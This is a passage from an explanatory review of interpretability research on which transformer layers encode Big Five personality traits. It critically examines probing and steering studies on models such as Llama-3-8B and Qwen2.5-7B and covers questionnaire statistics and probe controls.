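# Where personality traits are represented across the layers of language models

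## What does it mean for a personality trait to be represented in a layer?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They consist of a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the numbers it receives from the layer below. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks produce their output, have been trying to find which layers, and which components within a layer, represent personality traits such as agreeableness, neuroticism or openness. A developer who knows where a trait is represented may be able to change a chatbot's manner without retraining it.

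Published studies disagree about where personality traits are represented. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, could identify which trait a questionnaire statement describes from a model's activations about a fifth of the way through the network. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, found that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. But they gave the models different tasks, and "personality", "represented" and "where" can each mean several things.

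### One statement on its way through a model

A language model reading a statement from a personality questionnaire, such as "Is compassionate, has a soft heart", first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, which the model then looks up. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

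From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream. A layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling, a token's vector x passes through one layer like this:

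x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The residual stream after layer 20 is the embedding plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So if an early layer adds information that reveals the trait, a researcher searching layer by layer will often still find it twenty layers later, even if no layer in between has used it. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token of the answer.

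Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP block works on each token separately. Harada and Hamada place every statement in a fixed template that ends with the same words, and they read the vector of the last token in the prompt. Before the first layer, that vector is identical for all statements. Any later difference between the vectors for a statement about compassion and one about tidiness must therefore come from information that attention moved to the last token.

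The MLP block contains the components that many papers call neurons. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, write it, for models of the Llama type, as

MLP(h) = (σ(hW₁) ⊙ (hW₃)) W₂

Here h is the incoming vector of 4,096 numbers. The matrices W₁ and W₃ each expand it to 14,336 numbers. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. W₂ then shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers, which go into the residual stream. Each of the 14,336 intermediate positions is a unit, so the 32 layers have 458,752 units in total.

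Researchers can measure the same unit in different ways. Harada and Hamada measure it while the model reads a statement, taking its value just before σ at the last token of the prompt. Deng and colleagues measure it while the model writes a reply, counting the share of generated tokens for which its value after σ is above zero.

Counting conventions also vary. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same Llama-3-8B with 33 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer, the numbers you get if you count the embedding as a layer and each entry of the residual stream as a neuron. In the widely used Hugging Face implementation, which *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) reproduces, the layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so "layer 16" is the seventeenth. Relative depth makes models of different sizes comparable by setting the first layer at 0 and the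 last at 1, which puts layer 16 of Llama-3-8B at 16/31, or about 0.52.

### The Big Five and the questionnaire behind them

Psychologists commonly summarise differences in how people think, feel and behave with five broad traits, the Big Five. Researchers cannot observe these traits directly, so they infer them from questionnaires in which people rate how well short statements describe them, and from which ratings go together. For example, people who call themselves compassionate also tend to call themselves polite.

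Harada and Hamada used the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), a 60-item questionnaire that Soto and John (2017) introduced in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. It has 12 items for each trait, divided into three narrower facets of four items each. Soto and John also renamed neuroticism and openness, because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis in everyday speech and people outside psychology tend to think "openness" means sociability.

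| Trait | Name in the BFI-2 | Facets |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open-Mindedness | intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | organization, productiveness, responsibility |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, energy level |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | compassion, respectfulness, trust |
| Neuroticism | Negative Emotionality | anxiety, depression, emotional volatility |

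Half of the items for each trait describe its low pole. For Agreeableness, "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" is a high-pole item and "Feels little sympathy for others" is a low-pole item. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses the low-pole items, so strong agreement with the second statement lowers the Agreeableness score. Soto and John balanced the poles because some people agree with almost any statement. With six items for each pole, the effect of that habit on the score cancels out.

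The link between an item and its trait is statistical. When Soto and John analysed the answers of 1,000 adults, all 60 items were most strongly associated with the trait they were meant to measure. The strength of that association, called the loading, runs from 0 to 1 in size; it averaged 0.60 and was as low as 0.41. An item with a loading of 0.41 shares about a sixth of its variation with its trait. A model that assigns such an item to a different trait may be reflecting an association that is weak in the human data too.

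### Recognising a trait and expressing one

Harada and Hamada give a model one BFI-2 statement and a list of the five trait names, and instruct it to "answer with exactly one label from the list". The correct answer for "Feels little sympathy for others" is Agreeableness, the same as for the statement about the soft heart. This is trait recognition, in which the model only has to classify the statement and does not have to act agreeably or disagreeably itself.

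A model expresses a personality trait through word choice and tone over many tokens, rather than by naming the trait. Deng and colleagues give the model a one-line instruction, "you are an extraverted person" or the same with "introverted", and then ask it about an everyday situation. In an example from Ju and colleagues, a model instructed to be extraverted says of Murano, the Venetian island of glassmakers, that it adores "the vibrant energy of this place".

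In recognition, a compassionate statement and an unsympathetic one both count as Agreeableness, and both are separated from statements about, say, tidiness. To look for expression, Deng and colleagues instead compare a trait's two poles and keep the units that behave differently between them. An internal signal for "this statement is about Agreeableness" could therefore be equally strong for kind and unkind statements, and there would be no reason to expect that amplifying it would make the model kinder.

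### Reading a trait with a linear probe

The usual tool for finding out what a layer contains is a linear probe. Researchers run labelled statements through the model, store the vector h at one layer, and train a simple classifier on those vectors. The language model itself does not change. For a statement x and a trait label y, the probe computes

p(y|x) = softmax(Wh + b)

With Llama-3-8B and five traits, W is a 5 × 4,096 table of weights and b is a list of five constants. Multiplying the layer's activations by W and adding b gives one score per trait, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and plot accuracy against depth. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on the BFI-2, which has the same number of items for each trait.

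If a probe is highly accurate on statements it was not trained on, the layer's vectors differ by trait in a way that a weighted sum of their entries can pick up. Accuracy on the training statements would not show this, because with only sixty statements and 4,096 entries per vector, a linear classifier can nearly always sort its training examples perfectly, even when the labels are random.

Even a probe that correctly places unseen statements may not have captured the whole trait. The four items of the Conscientiousness facet "organization" are all about order and mess. A probe trained on three of them can place the fourth because it is also about tidiness, even if nothing in the probe's vector connects tidiness with being reliable or hard-working. A stricter test would leave a whole facet out of training at a time.

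*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further reasons for caution. Probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so their accuracy needs a baseline. One check is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels. If it still does well, its success is partly memorisation. Belinkov's main objection is that the probe is trained separately from the language model, so its success does not show that the model uses the same information when it answers. In experiments he describes, probes recovered properties that were of no use for the task the original model had learned.

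Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

### Three meanings of "where"

A researcher who asks where a trait is represented may mean the layers where a probe can detect it. They may also mean the layers that contain selective units, whose individual activation separates statements about one trait from statements about all the others. Or they may mean the layers where an intervention, known as steering, changes what the model writes. For instance, Ju and colleagues altered the internal vectors of a model that had been told to be extraverted, and its answer then described Murano as "the epitome of Venetian anxiety".

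These can differ widely. Suppose a model with ten layers has to name the trait behind "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up".

- In layer 2, hundreds of units together add a pattern to the residual stream that marks the statement as being about Conscientiousness. Each contributes a little, and no single unit tracks the trait.
- In layer 5, twenty units respond to that pattern, each of them strongly and only for Conscientiousness. What they add to the stream goes into a part of the vector that no later layer uses.
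- Layer 7 works out the pattern afresh from the words of the statement and replaces the old copy. Layer 8 takes the new copy and settles the answer.

A probe can detect the trait from layer 2 onward. A search for selective units finds them in layer 5. Steering works only on the output of layer 7, because layer 7 erases any earlier change to the pattern and the answer is fixed after layer 8. In relative depth, the three results are 0.11, 0.44 and 0.67. Three teams, each using a different one of these methods, could correctly place the trait in the first fifth, the middle and the last third of the network.

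Some of this happens in real networks. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer along a probe's weights had a visible effect at that layer, but the effect faded within a few more layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reading and steering emotions in models that handle text, sound and images. In one model with 28 layers, numbered from 0, the probe did best at layer 27, the last, while steering worked best around layer 20. Pushing layer 27 toward joy raised the joy score of the model's text by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as pushing it in a random direction. Pushing layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. The paper calls this a 26-fold gap, which overstates the role of position because it compares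 four layers with one. Pushing layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, with a margin of error that just includes zero. There is good evidence that the last layer is a poor place to steer, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

The best layer for reading an attribute is sometimes close to the best layer for steering it. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech recognition models, found that the best layers for reading and steering speaker age were adjacent in one model. In another model, it found no relation between probe accuracy and steering benefit for speaker sex. Probe accuracy may therefore help narrow down where to intervene, but each case needs its own test.

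### From base model to assistant

Nearly all chat models are trained in two phases. In the first, a network learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The second phase, instruction tuning, turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. Many papers call this phase post-training.

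The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of a prompt and a good response, still by predicting the next token (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Some developers call only this step "instruction tuning".

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

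A further step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores the model's answers with a rule instead of human preferences. For example, the model attempts a maths problem, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of one or zero.

Human preferences also shaped Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant version of Llama-3-8B, through the choice of fine-tuning examples and through the DPO pairs. Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, had the language model write 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest as an example for supervised fine-tuning. It then trained the model with DPO. Meta repeated this cycle six times. It also tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm but stayed with DPO, which needed less computation and performed better.

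These details bear on the idea that agreeableness appears earliest because instruction tuning rewards cooperative answers. A friendly tone can lead a human rater to prefer an answer, but it doesn't improve the score from a program that checks sums. Different training steps could therefore affect a trait differently, and some developers release enough intermediate versions to study each step separately. For Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists a line of reasoning models trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, then some 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Another line goes straight from the same base model to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such intermediate versions to track how each step of post-training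 changes the relation between what a model represents and what it puts into its answers.

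## At what depth can a model tell which trait a statement describes?

Harada and Hamada looked for the Big Five traits in seven instruction-tuned models. From about a fifth of the way through each network, a linear probe could identify which trait a questionnaire statement describes, and it could still do so at the last layer. Four of the models have seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). The other three are smaller members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with two or three billion.

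### Sixty statements and a probe at every layer

Harada and Hamada's classification prompt lists the five trait names both before and after the BFI-2 statement. The researchers trained a five-way probe on the last token's vector at every layer. Because they had only 60 items, they used leave-one-out testing, in which a probe trains on 59 items and predicts the trait of the remaining one, repeating this until each item had been held out once. This required 1,920 small classifiers for the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B.

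Accuracy climbs steeply in the early layers, is high by a relative depth of about 0.2 (layer 6 in Llama-3-8B), and stays high through the last layer. The curves for the five traits differ in detail but share this shape. In an earlier conference paper on the four larger models, *大規模言語モデルにおける性格概念の表現位置と操作可能性*, Harada and Hamada (2026) suggest that the cues in a short statement can be picked up while the model is still processing the meanings of the words.

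The curve starts low because the method uses the last token's vector, which is identical for all 60 prompts before the first layer. The statement's own tokens already differ at that point, since "tidy" and "sad" have different embeddings. The steep rise therefore shows the layer at which information about the statement reaches the end of the prompt, which may be later than the layer at which the model first has it.

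### Small models and large ones

Within each family, the smaller and larger models have very similar curves. Harada and Hamada contrast this with geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. The probes improved steadily through the first half of the layers before levelling off, and they worked better in larger models. Harada and Hamada argue that geography depends on memorising facts about particular places, whereas recognising a trait depends on common vocabulary, evaluative language and familiar contexts, which a small model can also learn well.

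That is plausible, but the two comparisons cover very different ranges of model size. Gurnee and Tegmark's Pythia models run from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of 43. Harada and Hamada's widest range within a model family is two to seven billion, a factor of 3.5. Gurnee and Tegmark might not have found much of a difference for geography either over so short a range.

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes on a related task. They gave models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and trained probes to predict the same student's answers to others. They compared the correlations among the predicted scores with those among the students' real scores. The match was 0.73 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.84 for one with 14 billion, where 1 would be perfect. The models'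 own answers changed much more with size. Some of the match comes from training the probes on the students' real answers, but the result fits the idea that small models already contain much of the information a probe needs.

### Clusters that blur while the probe still works

Harada and Hamada also drew two-dimensional maps of the vectors with UMAP, a method that tries to keep points that are close in the full space close on the map. Each statement is a dot, coloured by trait. For each dot they computed a, its average distance to the other dots of its trait, and b, its average distance to the dots of the nearest other trait. These give the silhouette score:

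s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average score near 1 across all dots means tight, separate clusters, and one near 0 means overlapping clusters. In Harada and Hamada's maps, the score is higher in the shallow-to-middle layers and tends to fall in later ones, as dots of the same trait spread further apart.

The probes remain accurate in later layers, even though the traits seem to become harder to tell apart on the maps. This can happen because a silhouette score depends on all the distances between points, while a probe can ignore every direction that doesn't help distinguish the traits.

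Suppose the centres of two traits lie 4 units apart along one direction, and statements scatter around their trait's centre with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary halfway between the centres sorts about 98% of the statements correctly. If the standard deviation in a second direction is also 1, the clusters are easy to see and the silhouette score is about 0.6. Suppose later layers then add information unrelated to the trait, such as whether the statement is flattering, and this raises the standard deviation in the second direction to 10. The silhouette score drops to about 0.1, but the probe still sorts about 98% of the statements correctly because it gives the second direction a weight of zero.

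Some of the blurring may also come from the maps. Harada and Hamada computed the silhouette scores from positions on the map, and UMAP does not preserve long distances reliably. Scores computed from the full vectors would show whether the clusters really spread out.

### How much sixty items can show

Harada and Hamada publish their accuracies as curves, without a table of values. With 12 items per trait, a single item moves a trait's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. For the overall accuracy p on n items, the standard error is

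√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 60 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/60) = 0.052, or 5.2 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 90%. For a single trait, which has 12 items, the standard error is 11.5 points. The formula treats the items as independent, but items from the same facet resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The main result, 80% accuracy, is more than eleven standard errors above the 20% expected from guessing. Finer details of the curves are much less certain. In Llama-3-8B, layer 16, near the middle of the network, scores highest, but this is the highest of 32 scores on the same 60 statements, and three more or fewer correct answers would change it by five points. Small differences between traits, or between models with three billion and eight billion parameters, are similarly uncertain.

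### An answer that may already be forming

The prompt lists the same trait names for every statement, so the list can't reveal the answer. But it does give the model a task, and the model has to form its answer by the last token of the prompt. The unembedding, the model's final scoring step, is itself a weighted sum, apart from some rescaling. If the model is about to name the right trait, a weighted sum must already be able to separate the trait names at the last layer. We should therefore expect high accuracy at the end of the network for any model that can do the task.

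It is less clear what the probe detects at a relative depth of 0.2. The last token may already carry a rough summary of the statement, which would be there regardless of what the prompt asked for. Or the model may have begun to match the statement against the list. The second copy of the list makes matching easier because it comes after the statement, so its tokens can use information from the statement.

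Researchers could separate the two possibilities by training the same probes with a prompt that doesn't name the traits, such as one asking the model to count the words in the statement. If accuracy still rose by layer 6, the probe would be detecting the topic of the statement. The model's mistakes would also help, because if the model later names the wrong trait and an early probe predicts the same wrong trait, the probe is probably detecting the answer as it forms.

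### How far the words alone go

Harada and Hamada attribute the similar curves of small and large models largely to common vocabulary, which raises the question of whether the probe needs anything more. Items in the BFI-2 often repeat words. In the full item list in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an entry in an online collection of survey measures, "others" occurs in eight of the 12 Agreeableness items and in only one of the other 48, "Prefers to have others take charge". A rule that assigned every statement with "others" to Agreeableness would be right eight times out of nine. Three Openness items mention art or artistic interests, and three Neuroticism items contain "emotions", "emotional" or "emotionally"; no other trait's items do. Extraversion has no comparable marker; "Is talkative" and "Is full of energy", for example, share little wording.

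In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how well the wording of each item in the BFI-44, an older Big Five questionnaire, identifies its trait. They used a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into a vector, to compare each item with definitions of the five traits. The encoder matched 34 of the 44 items (77%) to the right trait, with no training on the items. Agreeableness items were the most similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.50, and Extraversion items the least, at 0.36. Items from different traits averaged 0.33. Based on wording alone, Agreeableness should be the easiest trait to identify.

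Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to hide the cues, changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The encoder now matched only 21 of the 44 items. They also asked eight chat models whether each item measured a given trait. The models' average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches, fell from 0.85 to 0.68. The models had relied partly on obvious words, but they still recognised many traits without them. The rewritten items may also describe their traits less well, which would itself lower the scores.

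The vocabulary objection has limits, though, because questionnaire items about the same trait are related partly through their similar meaning. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, studied a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had answered. For each item, they compared the item closest in meaning with the one most correlated in people's answers. With the best text model for this measure, the two matched for 30 of the 50 items. With plain BERT, an older language model, they matched for only four. So a probe that sorts statements by meaning is detecting something that also appears in human answers.

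However, similarity of meaning alone does not recover all five traits. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) grouped personality items by their embeddings, without using trait labels, and the resulting groups matched every Big Five trait except Extraversion.

### Controls for the early rise

The simplest way to check how much the layers add to the words is to train the same classifier on the text itself, using word counts or the average of the statement's token embeddings. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses runs of three to five characters instead of whole words, which would let a classifier connect "emotions" with "emotionally". If such a baseline reached 75% accuracy on the BFI-2 and the probe reached 80%, they would differ by only three of the 60 items, too few to show that the layers added much.

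Another check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which is similar to the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hsu and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted scores correlated. Their measure was 1.96 with the real labels and still averaged 0.70 with shuffled ones.

Leave-one-out testing complicates this check. When an Agreeableness item is left out, the training set has 11 Agreeableness items and 12 of every other trait. A probe that had learned nothing and always guessed one of the most common traits in its training set would score 0%, not the 20% expected by chance. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found this effect in ordinary classifiers. On random data, a logistic regression scored 0.23 on average on a scale where guessing should give 0.5. The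 bias lowers scores, so it can't explain Harada and Hamada's high accuracies, but it could make a shuffled-label baseline misleadingly low. Leaving out one item from each trait at a time would remove the bias. The BFI-2 lists its traits in rotation, so any five consecutive items include one from each trait.

The most direct way to check whether a probe relies on vocabulary is to test it on paraphrases that avoid the usual words. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which studies whether a model's activations show what capabilities a user's request calls for, ran a similar test using misleading words. On ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 94% accurate, compared with 83% for predictions from word counts. On requests with misleading words, accuracy fell to 60% for the probes and 39% for word counts. The activations clearly held more information than the word counts did, but the probes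 also relied partly on the words.

No study appears to have run all these checks on trait recognition layer by layer. The closest, *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026), tested emotions instead. It probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of Harada and Hamada's seven models, on 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and a baseline that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%. The probe at the best layer, at a relative depth of about 0.4, reached 63.6%. With 800 test descriptions, the standard error is under two points, so the probe's nine-point gain over the baseline is real, but the baseline alone achieves more than four-fifths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

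Accuracy in the emotion study also declined towards the last layers, whereas Harada and Hamada's stayed high. Bollepally and colleagues did not ask the model to name the emotion, and they averaged the vectors of all the tokens instead of using only the last one. Either of these differences, or the change of subject from traits to emotions, could explain the decline. If accuracy declined because the model was not asked to name the emotion, then Harada and Hamada's late plateau is partly due to their prompt. Harada and Hamada's experiment could be repeated without the trait names, using the 44 rewritten items that Song and colleagues have published.

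## At what depth is the personality a model is told to adopt encoded?

A model can recognise that a statement is about neuroticism without giving neurotic answers itself. To look for the personality a model expresses in its own answers, Ju and colleagues told models which personality to adopt and trained a probe at every layer to predict which instruction the model had received. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were fairly confident by layers 4 to 7 and almost perfect from about layer 12. But the prompts name the personality, so the probes may have detected little more than a copy of that name.

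### Three personalities and 1,600 topics

Each prompt begins "You are an AI assistant with the personality of", followed by neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness. It then instructs the model to answer accordingly and give its opinion of a topic, such as Murano. The topics come from PersonalityEdit, a benchmark that covers only these three traits, so the experiment leaves out openness, conscientiousness and the low pole of every trait.

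Combining 1,600 topics with three personalities gives 4,800 prompts. For each of 11 open models, Ju and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of these prompts and tested them on the remaining 1,440. Every topic occurs with all three personalities, so a probe can't infer the personality from the topic alone.

The paper gives two accounts of which token the probes read. Its method section says the "final output token", which would come at the end of the model's answer, but a figure caption and the appendix both say the last input token, which comes before the answer begins. The last input token is much more likely. Ju and colleagues report that training on the 4,800 samples took 0.1 hours, but the unedited model needed about 0.19 minutes to write one answer, so 4,800 answers would have taken about 15 hours. Unless the 0.1 hours excludes the time spent collecting the vectors, the vectors can't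 have come from the ends of the answers. The probes would then show what the model encodes at the end of the prompt, just before it replies.

### Measuring a probe's uncertainty

Accuracy only counts right and wrong predictions. Ju and colleagues use V-information, which also takes account of how confident the probe is. It is the drop in the probe's uncertainty once it sees the layer's vector:

I(R → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

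H(Y) = smallest average of −log f[∅](Y)

H(Y|R) = smallest average of −log f[R](Y)

Y is the personality in the prompt, and R is the vector at one layer. The classifier f gives each personality a probability. V is the set of permitted classifiers, here the linear ones, and "smallest" means the lowest value that any of them can reach. ∅ is an empty input, for which the researchers used a vector of zeros.

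A probe that gives the correct personality a probability of 1 has an uncertainty of −log 1 = 0. Without a vector, the best it can do with three equally common labels is to give each a probability of 1/3, so its uncertainty is log 3. V-information therefore ranges from 0, when the vector doesn't improve the probe's predictions, to log 3, when the vector lets the probe predict the correct personality with certainty.

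These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column converts each value I into eᴵ/3, the geometric mean of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct personality.

| Layers | Relative depth | V-information | Typical probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.417 | 0.51 |
| 4–7 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.881 | 0.80 |
| 8–11 | 0.26–0.35 | 1.044 | 0.95 |
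| 12–15 | 0.39–0.48 | 1.098 | above 0.99 |
| 16–19 | 0.52–0.61 | 1.100 | above 0.99 |
| 20–23 | 0.65–0.74 | 1.099 | above 0.99 |
| 24–27 | 0.77–0.87 | 1.099 | above 0.99 |
| 28–31 | 0.90–1.00 | 1.099 | above 0.99 |

### A scale that is full by layer 12

The maximum is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.0986. From layer 12 on, every average is within 0.002 of it, so the probes remove almost all the uncertainty about the label. One value, 1.0999, is slightly above the maximum. This can happen because H(Y) is estimated with a probe that gets an empty input, and the estimate can exceed log 3 if a random split leaves the three labels slightly unequal.

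The paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms, which don't fit the values. In base 2, the maximum would be 1.585, and a plateau at 1.0986 would mean that the probes typically gave the correct personality a probability of only 0.71. It would also be a remarkable coincidence for the curve to stay at ln 3 for 20 layers. The values were probably calculated with natural logarithms, which machine learning software usually uses for this kind of loss.

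The later layers already score the maximum, 1.099, so the score can't rank them. Layer 28 might represent neuroticism much more richly than layer 14 and still get the same score. Using prompts for both poles of all five traits would raise the maximum to ln 10, or 2.30, which might allow the layers' scores to differ.

The curve rises earlier than the paper's phrase "middle and upper layers" suggests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reaches 80% of the maximum in layers 4 to 7, around the depth where Harada and Hamada found that trait recognition levels off. Across the 11 models, the figure for these four layers ranges from 63% (Vicuna 1.5 7B) to 89% (the base version of Llama 2 7B). Harada and Hamada attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the task, since their models only had to categorise a statement. They may be right, but the difference is smaller than the two papers' summaries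 imply.

### Personality or a copy of the prompt?

For any given topic, Ju and colleagues' three prompts differ only in whether they contain the word "neuroticism", "extraversion" or "agreeableness". A program could classify every prompt correctly by searching for those words. A probe trained on the average of the prompt's token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, would almost certainly classify them all correctly too.

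As in Harada and Hamada's experiment, the rising curve shows the depth at which the information reaches the last token. We might see a similar curve if the prompt said that the assistant's favourite fruit was an apple, a pear or a plum. Running the experiment with fruit would be an easy way to find out how much of the rise is specific to personality.

In the last layers, the probes may instead be detecting the start of the answer, because the personalities begin their answers differently in the paper's examples. The agreeable version of Llama 3.1 begins "I'm so glad you asked about Murano", while the neurotic one begins with a stage direction for nervous laughter. If the first words reliably differ in this way, a probe could get the maximum score at layer 12 by detecting a copied word and at layer 31 by detecting the opening of the answer, even if no layer in between represented anything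 we would call a personality.

The probing experiment does little to rule this out. Varying the topics only prevents the probe from using the topic, and V-information only corrects for how common each label is. The paper's editing experiments provide stronger evidence against it, because moving vectors across the probes' boundaries changed the manner of the answers.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) examines prompts that do not name the persona. The researchers trained a probe on the last prompt token to predict which of three approaches would suit the situation the prompt described. The probe reached 65.4% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A probe on the input embeddings alone reached 59.9%, so simple features of the text account for more than four-fifths of the gain over guessing.

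The same experiment shows that a probe can score highly at the end of the prompt even when the model hardly expresses the trait in its replies. An instruction-tuned model's replies took the suitable approach only 30.8% of the time. When the situation called for a Stoic who would challenge the user, the probe detected this in 75% of cases, but the replies took that approach in only 5%.

### Llama as 406 fictional characters

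In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used long descriptions instead of the one-word instruction, and scores instead of the three labels. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and to briefly explain each answer. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" when answering as Tony Soprano, but strongly agreed when answering as Logan Roy, the patriarch in *Succession*.

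Frising and Balcells used the explanations as the character's description. They then told the model to respond consistently with a description and gave it one of ten tasks. Some tasks leave room for personality, such as describing a difficult decision, and others leave almost none, such as naming the primary colours. At every layer, they stored the activations at the last token of the prompt, the average over the whole prompt, and the average over the answer.

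For each trait and layer they then fitted a linear regression,

s = w·a + b + error

where s is a trait score and a is the average activation of all characters with that score. The weights w form the trait's direction. To see how strongly a new vector h points towards the high pole, one calculates w·h, a single number. Unlike a label, a score can distinguish a mildly extraverted character from a very extraverted one.

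### Why the adjectives matter more than the fit

Each trait has ten items answered from 1 to 5, so a character's total is one of 41 possible scores, from 10 to 50. Frising and Balcells averaged all characters with the same score, so the regression has at most 41 data points for each trait. Llama 3.3 70B has vectors of 8,192 numbers, so w has 8,192 weights, and the regression can nearly always fit the 41 scores exactly. Counting the ten tasks separately would give at most 410 points, which is still far too few to prevent an exact fit. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the trait.

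Frising and Balcells also report that the directions for different traits are close to perpendicular. This alone doesn't show that the model represents the traits separately, because two random directions in 8,192 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.01. The directions for the same trait agree reasonably well across the three ways of storing activations, which is more informative, although all three use the same characters.

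Frising and Balcells then tested the directions on new prompts, which asked the model to answer in keeping with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low pole of a trait. They projected the last token of each prompt onto the existing directions without further fitting. High-pole and low-pole adjectives separated cleanly, which would not be expected if each direction had merely fitted 41 numbers.

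ROC curves show how well each layer separated high-pole from low-pole adjectives. They compare the share of high-pole adjectives that a cut-off correctly identifies with the share of low-pole adjectives it misclassifies as high-pole, as the cut-off varies. The separation was best in the middle to late layers. In a model with 80 layers, that could be any of several dozen, so the result is evidence against the personality being encoded in the first layers, but it doesn't identify a particular depth.

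The copied-instruction objection also applies here, especially to the first stage. The paper's appendix prints Tony Soprano's description as a list of all 50 items, each with his answer and an explanation. If the model received it in that form, anyone could work out his scores by adding up the answers in the prompt. The descriptions also leave out the characters' names but don't hide their identities well. When Frising and Balcells showed this one to ChatGPT, it named Tony Soprano with 95% confidence.

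The adjective prompts also state the personality, but in different words from the descriptions. Tony Soprano's description says that he has "a bit of a temper", which shares no words with an adjective like "irritable". To pass this test, a direction has to place both on the same side, which requires capturing something about their meaning.

These directions could still be capturing something broader than the traits. Most high-pole adjectives for Agreeableness and Conscientiousness are compliments and most low-pole ones are not, so a direction that separated praise from criticism would do well on both traits. Applying the Agreeableness direction to the Conscientiousness adjectives, and vice versa, would show how specific each direction is.

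### Personality in text that nobody instructed

The best answer to the objection so far is to test a direction on text that comes with no instruction. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this with 385 traits, each a scale between two opposites such as joyful and miserable. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be a character with one of the traits, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and gave it situations in which people at the two ends of the scale would behave differently. The situations never mention the trait, although the instruction does.

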